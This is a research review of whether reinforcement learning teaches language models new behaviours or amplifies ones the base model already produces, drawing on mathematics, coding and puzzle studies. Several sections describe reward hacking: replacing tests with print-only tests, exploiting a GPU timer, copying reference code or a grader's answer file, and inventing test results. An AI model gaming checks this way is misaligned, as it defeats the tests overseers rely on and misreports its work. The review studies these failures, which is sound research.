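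Each step had 256 rollouts, so the first 25 steps contained 6,400. A strategy used in one rollout in a thousand would have appeared about six times in those steps, and one several times rarer could easily have appeared once. Training could therefore have amplified a strategy that the base model already sampled. The researchers could check this by searching a few thousand of the starting models' answers for replacement tests that check nothing.

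Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what counts as a passable output, which helped them cheat better. Selection alone could produce the same three phases. Tests with real checks decline quickly because they rarely earn reward, while print-only tests always earn it and so grow from the start, though they are too rare to notice at first. If print-only tests begin at 0.1% of rollouts and their odds grow by 20% a step, they make up about 9% at step 25 and half at step 38. These illustrative numbers ignore the likelihood that punishing one kind of replacement test also makes the other less likely.

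The rewards for honest work influenced whether the exploit returned. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept writing honest solutions and never went back to replacing the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, using caps from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought the exploit back sooner in both models. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' suspicion that exploits begin sooner when correct solutions are scarce.

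### Timers and copied programs

The experiments so far rewarded passing a test or meeting a fixed standard, but a reward for speed has no fixed upper limit. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster programs for graphics chips, using 250 tasks, each with a reference program. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's, so a program that ran twice as fast earned 2.

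In an early version of the run, 82 of the 250 programs produced by reinforcement learning (32.8%) exploited the timer. The timer measured only the chip's main queue of work, and these programs moved work to other queues. The average measured speedup was 18-fold, but moving the work did not make the programs any faster. After the researchers fixed the timer and added other safeguards, the average speedup was 3.1-fold and the median was 1.4-fold.

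The paper didn't measure how often the model exploited the timer before reinforcement learning. The preceding stage had trained the model on its own programs that ran correctly, regardless of speed, so nothing had yet rewarded the exploit. But programmers often use several queues for legitimate reasons, and the model had probably seen many examples, so a small base rate is more plausible than zero. Running programs from the earlier stage with a corrected timer would have shown which it was.

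The training method gave an exploit found by chance an unusual advantage, because each prompt showed the model two earlier programs with their scores, and the selection favoured high-scoring programs. If the early run worked this way, the model could have seen an exploit in its prompt soon after first producing it, and copying a program is far easier than inventing one. The exploit would then have spread through the prompts as well as the weight updates, and the final share of 32.8% would overstate how often the policy produced it without such examples.

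A larger false speedup does not necessarily produce a larger normalized reward, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If one program in a group of 16 far outscores the other 15, which all score the same, its normalized reward is about 3.9, however large the gap. Li and colleagues later capped this value at 1.5, which weakened the training signal from any single success, whether its speedup was real or false.

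The same normalization reinforces exploits more strongly when honest attempts fail. *Kevin* (2025) reports that early experiments training small models on similar tasks often ended in exploits, such as calling or copying the reference implementation instead of writing a new program. The researchers argue that exploits were probably the only outputs earning any reward, so the normalization reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 16 where only one exploit earns a reward of 1, its normalized reward is again 3.9. If eight honest programs also earn 1, the exploit's normalized reward falls to 0.9.

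The *Kevin* researchers switched to a more capable starting model and tightened the checks. They report no base rate for the copying, but it was probably well above zero, since repeating code is one of the easiest things for a language model to do.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Most developers don't publish checkpoints from training, so some researchers compare finished models instead. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that required several steps with files and software tools. A model could do the work or take a shortcut, such as copying answers from a grader's file left beside the task, or inventing test results for a model it hadn't trained. Thaman recorded such shortcuts as exploits whether or not the final answer was correct.

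DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited them 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four kinds of task. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples, a step R1-Zero skipped.

V3 and R1-Zero therefore share a base model, and Thaman didn't measure how often that model exploits the tasks. Fine-tuning may have made V3 exploit tasks less often than the base model would, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning. The base model's rate would be hard to measure, because a model with no further training may not use the tools well enough to finish a task, either honestly or by a shortcut. Thaman describes the comparison as observational, and as strong evidence of an association but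 not proof that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference.

The low figure for V3 is also based on very few exploits. The confidence intervals match about 275 scored runs per model, which would mean about two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in each of the four kinds of task, which are hard to reconcile with so few runs, since a single exploit in about 70 runs would already be 1.4%. These problems don't change the conclusion that R1-Zero exploits more often, because the difference between the overall rates is so large.

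On harder versions of the tasks, V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, so the ratio between them fell from about 23 to about 6. At 3.9%, exploits are common enough in V3 that reinforcement learning would sample them immediately. If the pretrained model exploits the tasks about as often as V3 does, R1-Zero's exploits are a case of sharpening.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model with a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks and rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones. OpenAI's o3, which relied more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning, had a rate of 11.8% on the standard tasks. These models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the Claude results suggest that the rest of the training, and what it rewards, matter a lot.

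### Exploits that the models already knew about

Some experiments tell models about an exploit in advance. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described exploits to their models either in the prompt or by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. The models then learned to use the exploits during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and some also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a replication with open models, using both prompts and documents. Exploitation was consistent across a range of models and settings, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some of the tests.

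The prompts and documents, like the cheating demonstrations in Countdown-Code, can raise the probability of an exploit before reinforcement learning starts. Judging whether reinforcement learning discovered the exploit requires knowing how often the same model would produce it before training without those prompts and documents, which the experiments weren't designed to measure. The experiments are good evidence about what happens after a policy learns to exploit its tasks, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning can find an exploit unaided.

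Prompts can greatly affect whether models learn to exploit flawed tests, and how quickly. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that checked the answers. They tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The base rate without that request was evidently low, but the article gives no usable figure, partly because many apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the faulty checkers had missed.

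This seems to conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, whose Qwen3 models often learned to exploit their tests. The number of exploits may explain the difference. In each of Deng and colleagues' settings, one general trick works on nearly every problem, so a model that succeeds with it on one problem becomes more likely to use it on the rest. With 26 kinds of flaw, a given trick works on only about 29 problems on average. EleutherAI also suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily generalize a tendency to exploit from one coding problem to another.

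A separate fine-tuning experiment supports that suspicion. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%. An exploit can therefore be rare in a model's ordinary answers because the model tends not to use exploits unless asked, rather than because it can't find them.

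Large commercial runs have also produced exploits without deliberate demonstrations. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report that general exploits in a frontier training run at OpenAI quickly spread to nearly every training environment, but the paper gives no base rate.

Researchers can try to estimate the rate of an exploit that is too rare to count. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and had the copy write some reasoning. The original model then continued from that reasoning, which made exploits more frequent. EleutherAI used importance sampling to correct for how unlikely the original model was to write such reasoning by itself. Early in training, when exploits are rarest, the method underestimated their rates by orders of magnitude, probably because it missed many other lines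 of reasoning that lead to the same exploit. An estimate of one in a million could therefore correspond to a true rate of one in ten thousand, at which a run with 1,000 rollouts per step would produce the exploit about once every 10 steps.

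## Mathematics problems: mostly answers the base model could already reach

Few studies of exploits report how often the base model produced them. Base rates are much better known for mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers and researchers can draw thousands of samples per problem. The results mostly point to sharpening, in which reinforcement learning makes correct answers far more frequent but the base model usually produces them too, given enough attempts.

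Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained policies with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics comparisons started from pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so earlier fine-tuning could not affect the results. Both models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of k answers was correct (pass@k). The trained policies solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models solved as many and usually more. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

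The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
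| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt success on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the policy solved about 58 fewer of them than the base model did within 256 attempts. The decline is small and doesn't happen in every run. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, one, Reinforce++, scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (69.7% against 69.1% on the test problems).

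The two models also solve mostly the same problems. One policy solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Another policy solved 20 of about 50 programming problems, and its base model solved all but one of those 20.

Two models can solve the same problems with different solutions, so Yue and colleagues also measured the solutions' perplexity under the base model. The policy's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more predictable outputs. This test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model to each problem, but larger measurements agree with it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, scored answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a trained policy's answers clustered where the base model's probability per token was highest. Nguyen, La and colleagues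 (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that a policy's outputs became steadily more probable under the base model as training went on.

Newer pretrained models can also solve hard problems occasionally. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B do so without worked examples in the prompt.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sorted questions into four groups: solved by both models, solved only by the policy (gained), solved only by the base model (lost), and solved by neither. For the first five policies in the table, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per question in other subjects. They tested OLMo-2 only on mathematics, with 256 samples.

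| Policy | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every policy lost more questions than it gained. Only 9 of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained were in mathematics.

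The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance because the base models had already solved most of the questions, which left more to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.7% of the 841 questions that its base model had failed, and failed 6.8% of the 2,563 that its base model had solved. The corresponding rates for AceReason-7B were 4.4% and 2.0%. Chance also adds to both counts. If both models solve a question once in n attempts on average, and each gets n attempts, there is about a 23% chance that only the policy solves it and an equal chance that only the base model does. Chance alone therefore can't explain why losses exceed gains, but it may account for some of ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains.

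Wu and colleagues separately tested an earlier ProRL policy on puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, where connected points need different colours, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and its base model solved 12%. Both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles with 20 points, ProRL solved 88% at the first attempt and the base model almost none, but the base model solved 90% within 4,096 attempts. If all the 20-point puzzles were equally hard, the base model would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts, often enough for a training run to find a solution by chance.

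With 8,192 attempts at the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL 83.3%, or 28 problems against 25.

The base models for ProRL, AceReason and Skywork all learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Another round of reinforcement learning may affect such models differently from pretrained ones. The difference could be large, because Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its pretrained starting model at every number of attempts. Their comparisons of reinforcement-learned policies with pretrained base models avoid this difficulty, and in most of them the base model still solves more problems when given many attempts.

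### Why training favours likely answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because it learns from the policy's own samples. Suppose a base model answers correctly with probability c. Keeping only its correct samples gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, −ln c. That is 2.1 nats if c is 12%, and 13.8 nats if c is one in a million. The researchers prove that, under idealized conditions and with a reward of 1 or 0, policy-gradient training leads to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

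Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the source of the samples matters by training a 3-billion-parameter chat model on science questions with four methods. Two of them, GRPO and a simpler method that only reinforced correct answers, used the model's own outputs. The other two used fixed examples, and one of these also trained the model to avoid wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own outputs reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence, whether or not they penalized wrong answers. The researchers say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

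Even the always-correct policy closest to the base model can be far from it. If the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts, that policy produces only answers that the base model almost never samples. The theory therefore predicts sharpening where the base model has some success, but it doesn't rule out training that favours very rare outputs.

The closest correct policy also doesn't explain why training loses some problems the base model could solve. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can't fall at any k if training only raises the total probability of a question's correct answers and keeps their relative proportions, as in the closest correct policy. Since pass@k often falls, real training must depart from that policy.

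Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between problems. Because of the shared weights, an update on solution A also changes the probability of solution B to another problem:

change in ln probability of B ≈ step size × similarity of A and B × advantage of A

The similarity is the dot product of two gradients, each giving the direction to move the weights to make one of the solutions more probable. When it is negative, reinforcing A makes B less likely. Correct solutions that the base model had written before training became less and less probable as training continued. After about 300 steps, the policy solved fewer test problems within 256 attempts than the base model. Across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference also correlated with a larger fall in pass@128.

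Common answers also have a head start. The idealized update described earlier multiplies an output's odds by a factor that doesn't depend on how rare the output is. An ordinary policy gradient has an extra factor, the output's own probability. If every output has its own adjustable number, each step changes that number by

step size × probability × advantage

An output that starts with a probability of one in a million and reaches one half in about 145 idealized steps would then need about 10 million steps of the same size. These numbers don't apply directly to real networks, which share weights between outputs, but a rare correct solution still gets much less reinforcement than a common one.

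Qwen2.5-Math, for example, solves some problems in prose and others by writing code. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, and in Nguyen and colleagues' runs the policy gradually stopped writing code. But code had initially been more accurate on Minerva, and the policy became worse at the problems that suited code.

An ordinary KL penalty doesn't seem to prevent such losses. Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. When they raised the policy's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the policy recovered only part of the lost coverage.

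Nguyen and colleagues had more success by training only on problems where the policy's most likely answer was wrong. They also replaced the usual penalty with one averaged over the base model's outputs, which discourages the policy from dropping solutions it started with. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 11.6% of the Minerva problems with one attempt and 66.9% with 256. These figures were 29.4% and 60.7% after training with GRPO, and 30.4% and 71.7% with the new method. The lost coverage therefore comes from common training recipes, and other forms of reinforcement learning can avoid it.

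Supervised fine-tuning also left the model able to solve more problems than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with each method. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 63.2% of the Minerva problems before training, 66.9% after fine-tuning and 55.2% after reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but they measured forgetting by performance on unrelated tests, whereas Wu and colleagues counted problems similar to those in training, including ones that the model rarely solved. Fine-tuning can also teach the model solutions that it would not have found by sampling from itself.

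### Better answers without training

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model, sampling differently from that model should achieve much the same result. Karan and Du tested this by raising the probability of every whole answer to a power α and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature is different because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose one first word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α at 2, sampling from the sharpened distribution produces the first word 57% of the time, because that word leads to the most probable answer. Sampling at the equivalent temperature produces it only 31% of the time, because the sharpening applies to the two words' total probabilities,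 0.4 and 0.6.

Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution, because calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible answer. They build an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, they pick a random position in the text so far, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to the two versions' probabilities under the base model. They repeat this 10 times per block. The procedure uses no information about whether an answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with a single final answer.

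| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained with GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, and power sampling achieved 87%. Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy therefore didn't require new abilities, or even information about which answers were correct. Power sampling also kept the variety that GRPO lost, and with many attempts it solved as many problems as the base model. But it uses about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer.

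Power sampling works only when correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. With α at 4, an answer that is 1,000 times less probable than another becomes a trillion times less probable. Power sampling therefore can't reproduce the effect of a training run that makes an improbable answer common because that answer earns a reward, as with the exploits in coding tasks.

### Lucky answers and thousands of attempts

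In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that lucky correct answers from faulty reasoning inflate pass@k at large k. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times.

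One study compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, a policy trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as usual. When an attempt needed correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the policy led on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model's training data predates those problems. The policy's advantage was less clear on MATH500 and the AMC23 contest problems, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

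Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, it has a positive average advantage, so GRPO reinforces it. However, after 180 steps of their own training run, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

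Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's lead of only three problems over ProRL on the 2024 AIME. The base model's final answers were more varied, with an entropy of 2.15 nats against ProRL's 1.24, so it had more chances to reach the right number by accident.

But luck can't easily explain all the results. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the correct answers to those a model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six problems and four of the policy's six. They also found the same crossover on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. The judge in the study by Wen and colleagues could make mistakes too, although the researchers checked some of its hardest cases by hand. The policy's lead at 1,024 attempts also doesn't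 show that the base model would never produce the same reasoning with more attempts.

Even when both models reason correctly, they may solve a problem in different ways, which pass@k does not measure. The perplexity measurements make it less likely that the RL-trained model uses a wholly unfamiliar method, since such a solution would usually have high perplexity under the base model. But one unusual step in an otherwise ordinary solution might not raise perplexity noticeably.

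Thousands of attempts are also far beyond ordinary use. Someone who asks a model to colour a graph once benefits if it succeeds 96% of the time instead of 12%. Finding the one correct answer among 2,048 attempts requires a reliable checker. Yue and colleagues consider 128 to 1,024 attempts realistic.

Large sampling budgets are appropriate, however, for explaining how the model found its answers during training, because a training run may draw hundreds of thousands of samples. It usually draws only a few for each problem at a time, so it would probably miss a solution to any particular problem that appears once in 2,000 samples. Across thousands of similar problems it would find some such solutions, and what the model learned from them could transfer to the rest.

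### Low surprisal with a large KL divergence

A policy can have a large KL divergence from the base model because its outputs have become less varied, even if they are all very probable under the base model. The mathematics policies of Yue, Nguyen, and Karan and their colleagues fit this description, unlike the overoptimized summarizer, whose summaries must have been improbable under the base model.

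A policy can become much more accurate without moving far from its base model. The minimum KL divergence needed to raise success on a problem from 12% to 96% is 1.9 nats. A policy that has moved much further may only have narrowed to one way of writing the solution.

ProRL may not fit this description, because its entropy per token rose during training. It has a high success rate on puzzles that the base model eventually solves, but that doesn't show whether it solves them in the base model's usual way. Wu and colleagues don't report how probable ProRL's solutions are under the base model.

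## Puzzles and search tasks the base model failed in every sample

Mathematics problems resemble pretraining text, so a base model usually has some chance of solving them. To study tasks where a base model has almost no chance, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented programming puzzles that could not have been in any model's training data. Part of their benchmark, DELTA, is based on Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010. Robots carry strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects each robot according to the colours on its tape. A factory has only two kinds of working part. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and a painter adds a colour to the end.

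Players of the original game built factories on a grid, and their solutions survive only as images on old websites. Sun and colleagues replaced the grid with a small text language they invented, wrote new puzzles for it, and explained the language in the prompt. The base model therefore could not have seen programs in this language during pretraining, though it had surely seen related ideas, such as machines that change state as they read a string.

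The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept a tape only if it contains a certain run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red. It had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The base model, a Qwen3 chat model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

The researchers published one of the failed attempts, which is close to a solution. The base model's attempt takes the right approach, which is to track how much of the pattern has appeared so far, but its program rejects the tape at the first wrong colour instead of starting the search again. The trained policy's program for the same puzzle also tracks the pattern, but returns to an earlier state after a wrong colour.

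### What 12,800 failures show

By the 3 ÷ n rule, 128 failures on one puzzle are consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. If the researchers sampled all 100 test puzzles 128 times, the 12,800 failures limit the average rate to about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. Each training step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. At the upper limit, a run would produce a solution about once every six steps, so the failures don't show that the base model was unable to solve the puzzles.

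Direct training provides a larger sample. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, the policy made no progress. The run had no KL penalty, so the weights don't change while every rollout fails, and each step draws another 768 samples from the base model. A hundred steps without a success would limit the average success rate to about one in 26,000. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the run had no successes or too few to learn from. *What Broke &amp; Why* describes a run where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps on a task well beyond the base model's ability. *LatentRevise* (2026), which tries to extract a training signal from failed rollouts, calls a problem "zero-hit" if none of the current group of rollouts solves it.

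### Partial credit followed by pass-or-fail reward

Sun and colleagues next rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This gave the policy something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Wrong programs can probably score too high under this reward. A program that rejects every robot, for example, passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

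The method that worked used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The rate then rose abruptly, and the final policy solved the whole family of problems.

Training with partial credit can find programs that selecting from the base model's samples probably would not. Best-of-n with the same partial-credit score would return the best partial solution in the sample, but the next sample would come from the same distribution. Training makes partial solutions common, so later rollouts are mostly variations on them, and a complete solution may be only a small change away. When the reward then switches to pass-or-fail, only complete solutions have a positive advantage.

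The published rates don't show that the warm-up made complete solutions more frequent, because the limit of 0.01% after partial credit is below the 0.023% that the base model's failures allow. The indirect evidence that it did is that pass-or-fail training worked after the warm-up and not before it. Luck could partly explain this difference, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical runs can end differently when successes are scarce, but several variants that started from the warm-up also succeeded. In one, the researchers added earlier successful programs to later groups, which made the rise happen sooner but slowed the final improvement.

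The success rate can rise suddenly without a sudden insight. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, when the success probability p is small, a group of G rollouts contains a success with probability of about G × p. Each step therefore provides more useful signal as the success rate grows. If every successful group raises the odds of success by the same factor, 1 ÷ p falls by a constant amount per step while p is small. If p starts at 0.01% and takes 450 steps to reach 1% with groups of 16, it reaches 50% in about eight more steps. If the odds grew by a constant factor per step instead, going from 1% to 50% would take another 450 steps.

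Sun and colleagues call the rise "grokking", a term for when a network memorizes its training examples and learns to generalize only much later. The resemblance is loose because the success rate here stayed near zero even on the training puzzles until the rise.

Repetition probably helped the policy through the long period when it rarely succeeded. With 742 training puzzles and 48 in each step, the policy saw each puzzle about 29 times in 450 steps. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, with the number of groups held fixed, six of 10 runs learned the rare action when each problem appeared once, and all 10 learned it when each appeared 32 times. Practice on a problem raised the chance of success the next time it appeared.

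### Other routes, failures and replications

Training on related puzzles can replace the warm-up. Sun and colleagues first trained the base model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The intermediate family about matching patterns led to near-complete success on HAS. The other, which treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, led to a low success rate. The intermediate task therefore had to teach something that HAS also requires, and similar difficulty was not enough.

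Partial credit also failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the program must put given colours at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose slightly, then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Painters can add colours only at the end, so a program has to do something like mark the end of the original tape, write the new colours after the mark, then move every original colour from the front to the back. Programs that do only part of this may pass few additional tests, in which case partial credit would give little guidance.

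An appendix reports the same long plateau and abrupt rise in three other settings, but none of them adds a second documented case of discovery:

- The same Qwen3 model learned another Manufactoria family, REGEX, where it already had a small rate of success. Its performance later collapsed when training continued.
- The same model also learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It could already solve some of the basic problems, so the researchers used pass-or-fail reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.
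- Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, learned HAS, but the paper gives no success rate for it before training.

These runs make it less likely that the abrupt rise is specific to one model or task. They don't show that the solutions were missing from the base models' samples.

Sun and colleagues also used the bouncing-object experiment to test transfer. They trained the policy on separate skills, such as handling a moving container or gravity, and tested it on problems that combined two of them. Success on some combinations rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%, even though the training data included no combinations. They suggest that skills are easy to combine in code because a program can join two simulation modules without a new strategy. The policy still almost never solved problems with specially arranged, perfectly periodic motion.

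### How the cost depends on the base model

Theory explains why credit for intermediate progress can make such a difference. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, with k possible tokens at each position. If the base model gives the correct response probability α, the number of scored samples that a form of policy gradient needs grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number is about k^N.

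A reward that checks the response after every token reduces the worst case from about kᴺ to about N × k. Suppose that a response has six tokens and the base model gives each correct token a probability of one in ten. The whole response appears once in a million samples. With a check after each token, finding the right one takes about 10 tries per position, or 60 in total. (The theorems include further factors, which these round numbers leave out.)

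Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, when only complete responses are scored, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the base model in the worst case. The proof doesn't rule out the successes in DELTA, because real tasks may be easier than the worst case. For example, a model can learn most of what a new puzzle requires from related puzzles.

However, the reward in the theorem is much more informative than the test scores in DELTA. It accepts a partial response only if every token so far is correct, so it never rewards a dead end. A program's test score can rise after a change that leads away from a complete solution. Token-by-token checks would also help a search that leaves the model unchanged, since most of the saving comes from keeping correct beginnings. Training is more clearly needed when only complete outputs are scored, as in DELTA, because a fixed model cannot build on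 the parts that worked.

A high starting probability doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case where the base model needs at most six samples, on average across prompts, to produce a best-scoring response, but the basic policy-gradient algorithm takes exponentially longer as the required accuracy increases. Early in training, other responses with fairly good scores become more common, so the average reward rises while the best response becomes extremely unlikely. The policy then takes a very long time to recover it.

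This happens even when the algorithm uses exact gradients, so unlucky sampling is not the cause. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty counteracts the decline only after the best response has nearly disappeared.

### Long training with a moving reference

Huang and colleagues show that a stronger penalty can work if training repeatedly resets the reference model to the latest policy. Each stage then makes a modest improvement without losing the best responses. For models with fixed internal features, they prove that the number of samples and training steps several algorithms of this kind need depends on the base model's coverage. The guarantee applies to amplifying responses that the base model can already produce, and does not ensure that training will find responses it almost never samples.

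Resets also let the policy move further from the base model under a given KL penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, m stages with coefficient β give the same result as one stage with β ÷ m. For example, two stages with β at 0.1 allow as much change as one with β at 0.05.

ProRL is the best-known example of long training with resets. According to Sun and colleagues, its developers reported that it extended what the model could solve on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model did badly. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this kind of training on the same small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training set contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs. The researchers reset the reference model and the optimizer state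 when results worsened or stopped improving, and one reset reversed a sharp decline in programming performance.

First-attempt success on the logic puzzles rose by an average of 54.8 percentage points. That gain doesn't show that the base model couldn't solve them. In the independent test by Wu and colleagues, it eventually solved nearly all of the graph-colouring puzzles. But the training recipe scored programs by the share of tests they passed, and it also gave partial credit on the puzzles and instruction-following tasks. Training could therefore have improved on partial solutions even when no rollout was fully correct.

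The resets probably didn't help by overcoming the KL ceiling in these runs, because the coefficient was only 0.0001, and at that value the formula allows almost any change for a reward gap of 1. *Scaling Up RL* reports instead that the KL term came to dominate the training loss and made the updates smaller. Clearing the optimizer's state may also have helped, as may the researchers' other changes between runs, such as adding data and penalizing answers that didn't end properly.

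Long training also requires the policy to keep trying unlikely continuations. Huang, Xu and colleagues found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) that standard GRPO suppresses rare uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A general bonus for variety made training collapse even sooner because it also encouraged irrelevant words. They instead penalized the policy for abandoning an unlikely but plausible token just because it appeared in a failed answer. With this penalty, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model stably for about 3,000 steps.

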